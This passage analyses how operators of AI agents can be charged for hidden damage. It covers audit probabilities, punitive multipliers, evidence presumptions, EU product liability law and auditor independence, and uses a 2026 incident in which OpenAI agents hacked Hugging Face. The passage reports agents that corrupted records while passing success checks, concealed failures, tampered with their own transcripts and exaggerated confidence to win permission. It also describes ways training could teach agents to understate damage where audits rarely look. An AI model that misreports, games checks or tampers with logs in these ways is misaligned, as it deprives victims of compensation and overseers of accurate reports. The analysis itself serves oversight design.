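In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend analysed a loan in which the borrower knows what a project earned and the lender can find out only by paying for an audit. In the best contract he found, the borrower pays a fixed sum without an audit, and the lender audits whenever the borrower says it can't pay that sum. Under such a contract, the operator in the clinic example would owe $180,000 by default, and the valuer would audit every operator that asked to pay less. If half of 100 incidents were minor, 50 honest operators would ask, and auditing them at $15,000 each would cost $750,000.

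Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that random audits are generally better, since a small chance of a heavy penalty can deter as well as a certain check. Suppose the valuer catches a false report with probability p and then charges the full loss plus a fine F. A truthful report of serious damage costs the operator $180,000. If the agent reports $20,000 instead, the operator expects to pay

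(1 − p) × 20,000 + p × (180,000 + F).

The false report is unprofitable if this comes to at least $180,000, which means that

F ≥ 160,000 × (1 − p)/p.

| Chance of catching a false report | Smallest sufficient fine | Full loss plus fine |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $160,000 | $340,000 |
| 10% | $1.44 million | $1.62 million |
| 5% | $3.04 million | $3.22 million |
| 1% | $15.84 million | $16.02 million |

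The fine grows without limit as p, the chance that the valuer finds the corruption, approaches zero, so no fine is enough when p is zero. But if p is 10% and audits never miss anything, the valuer would audit only five of the 50 honest low reports and spend $75,000. Reports of $180,000 need no audit, because an operator gains nothing by overstating its bill.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives the same condition for AI systems that submit proposals with supporting evidence, and adds the cost of preparing each kind of report. If a false report costs more to prepare, a smaller penalty should be enough. The printed inequality has this term the wrong way round, so it requires more deterrence when lying costs more.

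*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) considers many people reporting at once. An authority announces how often it will audit each kind of report, and the people reporting then settle into whichever stable pattern is worst for the authority. A higher penalty allows proportionally fewer audits. One example in the paper is China's fines for unlicensed exports, which are five to ten times the turnover involved. At a catch rate of 10%, the total charge needed, including the unpaid compensation, is ten times the $160,000 saving.

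They also show that when the audit budget is too small, everyone may misreport. Suppose the valuer can afford eight audits per 100 incidents and sets the fine at $1.44 million. If all operators are honest, only 50 report the low figure of $20,000, so a single liar faces a 16% chance of an audit and does better to tell the truth. If all 100 report $20,000, the chance falls to 8%, and operators with serious damage save money on average by lying. The same budget can therefore sustain either honesty or general lying. With more than ten audits, lying would no longer save money even if everyone else lied. AI agents might switch suddenly from one pattern to the other, since thousands of them can be copies of one model.

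The threat of an audit must also be believable. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) points out that a regulator that expects truthful reports has no reason to pay for audits once the reports are in, so it has to commit to auditing beforehand. The paper also sets the fine above the minimum, because at the minimum an operator expects to do equally well by lying or telling the truth. If audits catch 10% of lies, the valuer would have to raise the fine by $100,000 to make lying worse by $10,000 on average.

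### How likely an audit is to find the damage

The catch rate p is the chance that the valuer audits a report multiplied by the chance that the audit finds the damage. The chance of finding the damage can be very low. In one office task in *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), agents damaged records 20 times. In 18 of those cases, they left the status field unchanged and altered something else, such as a description or an implementation plan, and the task's automatic success check passed all 18.

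An auditor relying on that check would have found at most two of the 20. If the auditor examined half of all reports, p would be about 5% and the fine would have to be $3.04 million. The experimenters found the damage by comparing the whole system before and after each run. An auditor who had a copy of the original system and made the same comparison for half of all reports would raise p to about 50%, which would reduce the necessary fine to $160,000.

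*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) compared AI judges that read the record of an agent's actions with judges that inspected the system the agent had changed. The two types missed different harms. Giving one judge both sources worked less well than using two judges, because a judge that already had an account of events stopped inspecting the system. The wording of the record could also sway the judge that read it, which is a problem when the agent has written part of the record. So an auditor should probably inspect the clinic's files before reading the agent's report.

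*The Verification Tax* (2026) shows that the number of checked examples needed to verify a model's stated confidence grows at least with the inverse square of its error rate. If the model makes a tenth as many errors, an auditor needs roughly a hundred times as many examples. Deterring false reports is easier than verifying confidence, because deterrence depends on p, the chance of catching a particular false report, which need not fall as false reports become rare. The valuer must know p to set the fine. It can estimate p by planting damage, submitting false reports about it, and counting how many its auditors catch.

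Timing also limits what an audit can achieve. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, distinguish audits before a planner hands out a resource from audits afterwards. The planner can refuse anyone caught misreporting beforehand, but a recipient caught afterwards keeps the benefit, so the available punishment is limited. The planner in their setting can't charge money, so it deters lying by threatening people's chances in later rounds. A valuer could likewise audit an agent's forecast before the change, though it would have only the forecast to check. Refusing permission would cost the operator its $120,000 gain and spare the clinic any harm.

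### Damages multipliers and punitive damages

Law and economics scholars reached almost the same formula by studying punitive damages. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that if an injurer is held liable only with probability p, courts should set damages at the harm multiplied by 1/p. An injurer held liable one time in ten would then pay ten times the harm on that occasion, so that its average payment equals the average harm.

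For the clinic, that rule would give $1.8 million at a catch rate of 10%, compared with the $1.62 million in the table. The difference arises because the operator always pays for the visible outage. Only the hidden $160,000 escapes, so only that part needs multiplying:

20,000 + 160,000/0.1 = 1,620,000.

Multiplying the whole loss would be right if the operator paid nothing at all unless someone traced the outage to its agent.

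Both calculations concern the operator's average payment, but the constraint protects each victim separately. If operators lie anyway, nine out of ten clinics with corrupted records receive $20,000 each, and the tenth receives $180,000 plus any share of the fine it is legally due. A fine therefore satisfies the constraint only if it makes operators report truthfully. If it doesn't, the money might do more good in a fund that searches for the other nine clinics than as extra money for the tenth.

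American courts could not impose the largest of these sums as punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards far beyond a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional. Nine times $180,000 is $1.62 million, which is enough only if the catch rate is at least about 9%. Courts also normally require malice or recklessness, which is hard to show when no employee knew what the agent had left out.

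The law professor Gabriel Weil would relax that requirement for AI. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) addresses disasters so large that no company could pay for them and no insurer would cover them. Weil proposes charging for that risk when a related but smaller accident reaches court. If there were one $100 billion catastrophe for every 100,000 accidents like the clinic's, the punitive damages would be $1 million per accident, even if nobody had acted maliciously.

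Weil's proposal resembles the 1/p multiplier, because both increase damages in cases that courts can reach to make up for harm in cases they can't. For Weil, the cases out of reach are those where the injurer could never pay, rather than those where nobody catches the injurer. His award also depends on an estimate of catastrophic risk, which the AI's developer can probably make better than a court. A developer could therefore reduce its punitive damages by understating that risk, so the problem of hidden information would return and be harder to measure.

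### What a valuer can infer from silence

An agent may have records that are hard to forge, such as signed logs, but be free to withhold them. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that withholding such records may gain very little. Suppose the loss is equally likely to be $20,000, $60,000, $100,000 or $180,000, every agent knows which it is, and the valuer at first charges silent operators the average, $90,000. Operators with the two smaller losses will show their logs to get a lower bill. The average loss among those who stay silent is now $140,000, so operators with a $100,000 loss will show their logs too. Only operators with a $180,000 loss then stay silent, so the valuer can charge them that amount without seeing their logs.

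Ronald Dye explained in 1985 why this reasoning can fail. If some agents really don't know the loss, the valuer can't tell whether a silent agent is hiding bad news or has no news. Return to the two clinic cases and let k be the share of agents that know which one applies. Agents that know the case is minor disclose it. The silent group then contains the agents that don't know, whose average loss is $100,000, and those hiding a loss of $180,000. A charge that matches the average loss in this group is, in thousands of dollars,

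(100 − 10k)/(1 − k/2).

| Share of agents that know the loss | Charge for silence | What a concealing operator saves | Average overcharge when the agent doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $126,700 | $53,300 | $26,700 |
| 83% | $157,100 | $22,900 | $57,100 |
| 100% | $180,000 | $0 | No such agents |

The second row roughly matches the database experiment, in which a sixth of the damaging runs ended without a report, nearly always because the agent had used up its turns. If real agents fail to report that often for innocent reasons, concealment is still profitable. The rarer these innocent cases are, the more their operators pay for others' concealment.

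The no-one-worse-off constraint permits no shortfall, so the valuer should charge $180,000 whenever the agent stays silent, however likely it is that the agent doesn't know the answer. But an operator whose agent can't learn the answer will then give up a change worth $120,000, even though the average loss is only $100,000.

A valuer can reduce the conflict by requiring agents to keep logs, which brings k closer to 100%. Operators already have some reason to keep logs, because they can produce the favorable ones and withhold the unfavorable ones. But the Grossman-Milgrom argument works only if the valuer notices that something is missing. An operator that produces a complete log of the outage may appear to have disclosed everything, even if it withheld its agent's log of file changes. The valuer therefore needs a list of the records that every agent must keep, so that it can treat a missing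 record as a failure to disclose.

### Presumptions against the party that withheld the evidence

In *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), an English court presumed the worst about evidence that a party withheld. A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones and returned the empty setting. The judge told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the stones and showed that they were not of the finest quality, they should award the value of the best stones that would fit. This presumption gave the goldsmith a reason to produce the stones if they were poor, and ensured that the boy was fully compensated if the goldsmith did not produce them.

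The empty setting also limited the award, because it showed how large the stones could have been. An agent's permissions could limit an award in the same way. If the operator withholds the log, the valuer could assume the worst damage the agent could have done with its access. An agent with access only to the booking service could not have altered patient records, so its operator would face a much smaller presumed loss. Operators would then have a reason to give agents only the access they need.

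In two American antitrust cases, the Supreme Court applied a milder version. In *Story Parchment v. Paterson* (1931), a company sued rivals that had conspired to drive it out of business. The court held that a victim who has proved some damage may recover a reasonable estimate even if the exact amount is uncertain. In *Bigelow v. RKO* (1946), film distributors had conspired to keep a Chicago cinema from showing films early, so nobody could know what it would otherwise have earned. The court let the jury estimate the loss by comparison, reasoning that the wrongdoer should bear the risk of uncertainty that its own wrong created.

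Neither case excuses the victim from proving that damage occurred. A clinic that has found a few corrupted records could use them to argue for a generous estimate of the rest. A clinic that knows only about the outage is certain of $20,000 in damage and merely suspects something else, and a court could easily treat the corruption as a separate harm that the clinic has not proved.

American rules on lost electronic evidence are also gentler than *Armory*. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve data that it should have kept for a lawsuit and nobody can restore or replace the data. The court may then order whatever is necessary to cure the harm to the other side. But it may presume that the data were unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of them, not if it was merely careless.

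An operator that deletes its agents' logs every 30 days would therefore usually be safe if the clinic discovered the corruption six months later, because nobody expected a lawsuit when the operator deleted them. It is also unclear whose intent would count if the agent deleted its own log. To stop operators from choosing short retention periods, a legislature would have to require them to keep logs whether or not anyone is likely to sue, and apply the presumption whenever they fail to do so.

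### The European Union's directive on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies similar presumptions to software, including AI. The manufacturer of a defective product must pay for certain kinds of damage even if it was not careless. Manufacturers include companies that sell a product under their own name or develop one for their own use, so an operator might count as one, but it might not if it only uses another company's agent.

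Under Article 9, once a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets. Article 10 requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

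None of these presumptions covers the amount of the damage. In *Armory*, the jury presumed the value of the missing stones. A European claimant whose opponent withholds the logs gains only a presumption that the product was defective, and must still prove what she lost. To get that presumption she must first pass the plausibility test, and a person who doesn't know about a hidden harm has no facts to present.

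The directive also doesn't cover most of the clinic's loss. Only natural persons can claim, and they can't claim for data used for professional purposes. If a corrupted allergy record led a doctor to prescribe the wrong drug, the patient could claim for the injury, but the clinic could not claim for rebuilding its files. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), companies that sell agents under their own brand will likewise be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses.

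Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after 8 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the deadline, lists three countries as finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known public progress. On 3 November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Reed Smith gives the number and date of Lithuania's act, so it seems more reliable on Lithuania. Ireland still had no published draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although its government said it would meet the deadline.

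National versions of the directive may differ in ways that matter when information is hidden. Finland and Sweden propose easier tests than "excessive difficulties", though Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows this. Some countries are writing new disclosure rules, while others are relying partly on existing ones.

Italy has gone further on its own with a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives anyone harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the liable party's insurer (Mondaq, *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*). The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability directive, which might have helped victims whom the product rules exclude. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses renewed calls for such a directive, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI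 liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are divided over the idea.

### Operators without money and agents that didn't know

A fine of $1.44 million deters only an operator that can pay it. If the most an operator can pay on top of the full loss is F, the condition for the fine can be turned round to show how often the valuer must catch false reports:

p ≥ 160,000/(160,000 + F).

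If an operator has $500,000 to lose, the valuer must catch 24% of false reports to deter lying. If the operator can pay only the original $180,000, it has nothing more to lose by lying, so the valuer would have to catch every false report. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) derive the same trade-off in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* for students who grade their own exams and face a cap on penalties. Their best schemes can save on audits by guaranteeing every student a minimum grade, even if they don't deserve it. The equivalent here would be a discount on every operator's bill, which the victims would pay for.

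A large fine can also fall on an operator whose agent missed the corruption and honestly reported $20,000. This is less unfair on average than it looks, because at the minimum fine the operator expects to pay $180,000 in a serious case, equal to the harm caused, whether its agent lied or made a mistake. But the payments are very uneven, with nine small bills for every one of $1.62 million. Any fine above the minimum makes honest operators pay more than the harm on average.

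Exempting honest mistakes would create a worse problem. If an operator owes only the true loss when its agent didn't know, then at a catch rate of 10%, a serious case costs it an average of $36,000 with an uninformed agent and $180,000 with an informed and truthful one. The operator would save $144,000 by keeping its agent from checking the files. An exemption would therefore have to depend on whether the agent carried out specified checks, which an auditor can verify more easily than what the agent knew.

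Some penalties don't distinguish occasional mistakes from abuse. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studied systems in which AI agents report each other's violations and a verifier checks the reports. In one version, the system removed any agent whose report the verifier rejected. This discouraged floods of false reports, but it punished well-behaved agents that made an occasional mistake as harshly as agents that abused the system. A fine proportional to the understatement would at least be lower for small mistakes.

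### From the operator's fine to the agent's report

These calculations all treat the agent and its operator as a single party that compares expected costs. In practice the agent writes the report but the operator pays the fine, so the fine can change the report only if the operator or the model's developer responds by changing the agent's instructions, tools or training.

Changes to tools may be the most dependable response, because an operator facing a large charge for missing information would soon reserve a turn for the agent's report and attach an automatic list of changed files. Instructions seem less dependable, since Guo and colleagues found that telling agents not to hide failures helped only a little.

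Training could change an agent's reports more deeply, but many operators rent a model they can't retrain, so the fine would have to reach the developer through a contract or a lawsuit. Training an agent directly on the fines its operator pays would also penalize the understatements that auditors caught and reward the ones they missed. The agent could learn to report honestly about the files auditors usually inspect and understate damage everywhere else, much as some models learned to evade lie detectors. Training on planted damage would avoid part of this problem.

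### When the same report decides whether the agent may act

Developers could instead reward accuracy directly. Suppose an agent must state the probability r that its planned change will be harmless. The Brier score, a standard method, subtracts from the agent's reward the squared difference between r and the outcome, which is 1 if the change was harmless and 0 otherwise. If the agent actually believes the probability is t, reporting r lowers its expected score by (r − t)² compared with reporting t, so it does best by reporting t. Economists call such a rule strictly proper.

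Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, prove that this no longer holds if the same report also decides whether the agent may act and the agent gains from acting. Let the weight on accuracy be w, the reward for acting be g, and the lowest probability that wins permission be m. An agent whose honest figure t is below m will exaggerate if

g > w(m − t)².

If w = 400, g = 1 and m = 90%, an agent that believes its change is 88% likely to be harmless loses 0.16 points of accuracy by reporting 90% and gains 1 point by acting, so it exaggerates. An agent that believes the figure is 80% would lose 4 points to gain 1, so it tells the truth and doesn't get permission. Every agent whose belief is between 85% and 90% does better by reporting 90%, and these are the borderline cases where the valuer most needs an accurate figure.

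The valuer can anticipate this and raise the requirement to 95%. Agents whose honest figure is at least 90% will then exaggerate if they have to, and the rest will not find it worthwhile, so the right changes go ahead. But an agent that reports a 5% risk of corruption may believe that the risk is 10%. If the clinic is paid in advance for the risk of losing $160,000, a payment based on the report would be $8,000, while the expected loss by the agent's own estimate is $16,000. The threshold can therefore permit the right changes and still leave the clinic undercompensated. If the reward for acting is large enough compared with the penalty for inaccuracy, the requirement would have to exceed 100%, and no threshold can sort the cases correctly.

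Exaggeration of this size also takes a long time to detect. An auditor needs the outcomes of about 300 comparable changes to distinguish a 90% success rate from a 95% one with a 5% chance of error either way. Lovén and colleagues show that the required number generally grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration.

They call their result a trilemma because, if some of the most useful actions are too risky to meet the standard, an agent can't always choose the most useful action, report its confidence accurately and receive permission. They also tested 540 configurations in which a selection rule picked the best of several model outputs, and found the predicted exaggeration in three families of open models. The mathematical model assumes that the agent knows its true chance of success, but the proof doesn't require deliberate lying because it concerns what the reward favours.

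One remedy is to bind the agent to truthful reports and pass risky tasks to a more competent decision-maker. This commitment has to be enforced, because the reward alone still gives the agent a reason to exaggerate. Another remedy is to have one system choose the action and a second, rewarded only for accuracy, supply the probability. OpenAI's confession training used a similar separation, rewarding the confession independently of the answer. The second system must have all the information the acting agent has, and it must be accurate near the threshold, because the number of risky changes it lets through rises in proportion to its error.

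## Who chooses, pays and informs the valuer

A fine for false reports works only if the auditor looks for hidden damage and reports what it finds. An operator that chooses its own auditor can lower its bill without anyone lying, by hiring one that doesn't look hard. A valuer is independent to the extent that someone other than the operator chooses it, its pay doesn't depend on its figure, it can get evidence without the operator's consent, its tools don't make the same mistakes as the agent, and it can publish what it finds. Experiments on auditors, expert witnesses and estate agents show how large the errors can be when some of these conditions aren't met.

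### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to submit a yearly pollution audit. The plants traditionally chose and paid their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state's regulator, that changed this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. For two years the regulator randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

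Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the engineers' measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

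The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements each contributed to the improvement. A regulator that copied only one of them might get much less. But the fall in pollution is encouraging for the no-one-worse-off constraint, because it suggests that firms change what they do, not just what they pay, once they expect an accurate report.

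Under the old system, auditors reported only about 12% of the plants that were over the limit. If a valuer relied on auditors like these to find corrupted records, the fine needed to make lying unprofitable in the clinic example would be about $1.2 million, even if the auditors checked every report.

### Experts who know which side hired them

The Gujarat auditors had a financial motive, since a plant could hire someone else the next year. Experts can also come to favour their client's side without any promise of future work. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same four offenders from their case files. The researchers led some of them to believe that the prosecution had hired them, and others that the defence had. Everyone scored the offenders' risk using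 two standard systems.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defense. The gap reached 0.85 standard deviations in one case. It was generally smaller on the scoring system that relies mostly on facts such as age and past convictions, and larger on the one that requires the expert to judge someone's personality. Because the researchers assigned the sides at random, lawyers picking sympathetic experts can't explain the gap. Lawyers do pick them in real cases, which probably widens it.

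If damages experts behaved similarly and their valuations of a loss had a standard deviation of $10,000, an operator's expert and a victim's expert would differ by up to $8,500 on average, even if both were honest. The difference should be smallest for losses that an expert can read off an invoice and largest for losses such as a leaked medical history. Stricter valuation methods might therefore reduce this bias when the client's identity can't be hidden from the expert, but they are hardest to write for the losses where the bias should be largest.

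### A valuer who has seen the agent's estimate

A number can influence a valuer even when the operator neither chose nor paid that valuer. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, Northcraft and Neale (1987) asked estate agents and business students in Tucson, Arizona, to value a house. Both groups toured the house and received a pack of the usual information about it and its neighbourhood. The packs differed only in the asking price, which ranged from 12% below to 12% above an independent appraisal of $74,900.

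| Asking price shown | Estate agents' average valuation |
|---|---|
| $65,900 | $67,811 |
| $83,900 | $75,190 |

The asking prices differed by $18,000 and the estate agents' valuations by $7,379, or 41% of that. Psychologists call this influence of the asking price "anchoring". The students' figure was 48%, so professional experience reduced the effect surprisingly little. The students tended to admit that the asking price had influenced them, while most of the estate agents denied it.

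Now suppose a valuer would have put the clinic's loss at the true $180,000, but first reads the agent's estimate of $20,000. If the estimate has the same pull as the asking price did, the valuer's figure becomes

0.59 × 180,000 + 0.41 × 20,000 = 114,400,

and the clinic is $65,600 short. The calculation is a stretch, because the experiment tested prices within 12% of the appraisal and a valuer might dismiss a number that is too low by a factor of nine. An operator that understands anchoring could simply choose a less absurd one. Hiring more valuers doesn't solve the problem if they all read the same estimate, because they will all err in the same direction.

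Mortgage appraisals show how an anchor can bias a valuer who is under pressure to agree with it. American lenders usually tell the appraiser the price the buyer has agreed to pay. Calem, Lambie-Hanson and Nakamura (2015), in *Information Losses in Home Purchase Appraisals*, found that about 30% of appraisals in their sample matched that price exactly and fewer than 10% fell below it. Some agreement is natural, because the agreed price is good evidence of what a house is worth, but honest errors would put far more appraisals below the price. Exact matches were also more common when a slightly lower appraisal would have moved the borrower into a more expensive class of mortgage insurance.

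Eriksen and colleagues had a cleaner comparison because they studied two appraisals of the same foreclosed houses, and an agreed price was available only for the later one. Appraisers who knew the price gave higher values, partly by choosing and adjusting the comparable sales differently. A reader of such an appraisal would see an ordinary calculation and have no reason to suspect it.

An operator could use a valuer in the same way, by proposing to pay $20,000 and asking for confirmation. If half of all outages corrupt records, and the valuer confirms the figure in every minor case and in 90% of the serious ones, the clinic learns almost nothing from a confirmation, because the chance that its records were corrupted falls only from 50% to 47%.

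Changing who picks the appraiser seems to help. In 2009 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of American mortgages, began requiring lenders to keep their loan staff from choosing appraisers. Ding and Nakamura later found that the rule made inflated valuations less likely and low ones more common.

A valuer shouldn't ignore the agent's estimate, because it may be the only sign of hidden damage. To avoid being anchored by it, the valuer can work out and record a figure before opening the estimate. Forensic scientists use a similar procedure, called linear sequential unmasking, to stop a suspect's fingerprint from influencing how an examiner reads the print from the crime scene. If the estimate is far above the recorded figure, the valuer can use it to decide where to look for hidden damage. If it is far below, the valuer should keep the recorded figure until the operator produces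 records to support the lower one, since the operator gains from a low valuation.

### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident

AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine their agents' conduct. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

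| Condition | Terms of the investigation |
|---|---|
| Choice | OpenAI invited the investigators, set the dates they could cover (26 June to 13 July) and agreed seven questions with them |
| Pay | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Evidence | Records that OpenAI selected and supplied, with no direct access to its systems or to the main model involved |
| Tools | Mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack |
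| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but METR could describe the scope and terms |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that nearly all the records METR read were made in a narrower window, from 7 to 13 July.

The payment terms look like the smallest problem. METR is funded by donations, and says AI companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. According to its updates page, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so credits worth $400,000 would hardly tempt it.

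Access to evidence was a bigger obstacle, and METR's method of measuring it would be useful to any valuer. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, step-by-step records of what single agents did. On their second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from a separate archive of messages between agents and looked for the transcripts in which agents had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators traced only three of these. OpenAI, searching more thoroughly, traced six. It then repeated the test on a larger sample, concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and supplied about 1,200 more, some overlapping with the first set. In a final test, the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and probably six more to an agent.

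The clinic's valuer could check the operator's log in the same way. The clinic's own system may show which files changed during the outage, even if nobody knows which changes did harm. The valuer could draw 100 of those changes at random and look for each one in the log the operator supplied. If only 30 appear, the log is incomplete.

Agents had also made some of the records inaccurate by altering entries in over 7% of the transcripts. Every case METR found was a small, obvious test. METR looked for subtler tampering and found none, but it could not rule it out, because tampering that worked well enough might leave no trace in the transcript. In October 2026 METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as they protect critical security systems. For a valuer, that means keeping the log where the agent can't write to it.

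The investigators had to leave most of the analysis to AI agents because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (fragments of words). One of these agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The analysing model's accounts also tended to favour whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious, and a second copy, asked to review that account, suggested that the first had been too harsh. METR thought such errors probably remained in its findings, and was less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can check by hand.

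### What the incident cost, and who was asked

The investigation could not have priced the damage because its agreed scope excluded the extent of the security breach. Other people published figures, but those measure different things.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and for complete records of what its agents had done. Jacobs explains in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that Delangue did not ask for cash, and wanted developers and researchers to use the computing power to build defences. The sum is therefore a proposal for the whole field, not an estimate of what Hugging Face spent on rebuilding its systems, which could be far higher or far lower.

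The most detailed cost estimate is for the operator. According to Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026), OpenAI spent 3 million hours of processor time investigating its own agents, and three infrastructure experts valued that time at between $4 million and $15 million. This figure is little help in estimating the victim's loss. If anything, it shows how much it can cost to find out what happened, and a victim would have to pay for a similar investigation and conduct it without the logs.

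Hugging Face first described the damage by what the intruders had reached. Scientific American reported that the intruders had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that the company was still checking whether customers' or partners' data were affected. If so, those customers and partners would be victims too, and a settlement between the two companies might not include them.

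eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* notes that OpenAI was already helping Hugging Face and taking part in a forensic investigation, but had not publicly agreed to either demand. In early August Delangue would say only that the two sides were having good talks. He also gave a reason for not suing, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian report of his interview with CNN. A company of about 200 people has neither the means nor the wish to fight the largest AI developers in court for years. A clinic would be in a much weaker position.

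Constantin (2026) reported on 30 September, in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, that a lawsuit did follow. OpenAI says the suit is without merit. The court could issue an order to prevent future attacks without working out what the last one cost.

### Whether the investigation was independent

In online discussion of the report, some readers praised the investigators but rejected the word "independent". They argued that a company has editorial control if it can remove text and decide whether to invite the same people next time, even if it never uses that control. They also objected that the scope left out how the behaviour arose and whether it was part of a wider pattern. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, instead criticised the method, treating the case as a failed real-world test of the hope that people can use AI to counter AI.

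METR answered some of this in the report. It said a comparable investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help. It praised OpenAI for sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts and for inviting the team back twice after METR pointed out gaps. It also said OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from the omissions marked in the report.

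The terms of METR's reviews had improved. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says nobody should call METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude an audit, partly because METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found. For METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. In 2026 METR could at least publish the conditions it worked under, so readers could judge them.

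METR wrote that it depends on good working relationships with companies, and that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders after the next incident. It said that this had affected its judgment calls about drafting and redactions, although it stood by its substantive conclusions. The Gujarat auditors also needed to be invited back, though for commercial reasons rather than METR's public-spirited ones. In both cases the party under examination decides who examines it next, and a valuer chosen that way would have a reason to underestimate the harm.

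Some of the critics wanted something like the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air crashes. The Board can demand evidence and write its own conclusions, but it doesn't price losses either. Federal law also keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, although courts admit its investigators' factual findings. METR has proposed independent investigations of serious incidents, which would focus on what drove the agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Both kinds of investigation would help a valuer establish the facts, but someone other than the investigators would still have to turn those facts into a sum for each victim.

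### Valuers that share a model

METR's difficulties with GPT-5.6 Sol suggest a more general problem, because valuers will probably use AI models to read logs too long for any person to finish. A valuer that uses the same model as the agent may miss whatever the agent missed. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that language models acting as judges tend to favour their own writing, and Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that such judges also favour models similar to themselves. An agent's damage report could therefore look more convincing to a valuer that uses the same model than to anyone else.

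Using models from different companies reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared over 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes even when different companies built them.

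A panel of valuers with shared errors can look precise while being badly wrong. If each valuer's error has standard deviation σ and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n valuations has a standard deviation of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

An observer who assumes that the valuers are independent would judge the average's accuracy by how much they disagree, and would expect an error of only σ × √((1 − ρ)/n), where σ is the standard deviation of each valuer's error, ρ is the correlation between their errors and n is the number of valuers. With ten valuers and σ at $10,000, this expected error falls as the correlation rises, while the actual error of the average grows.

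| Correlation between errors | Typical error of the average | Error that the disagreement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| 0.5 | $7,400 | $2,200 |
| 0.9 | $9,500 | $1,000 |

Ten copies of one model might come close to the bottom row. They would agree closely with one another, and a court could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation.

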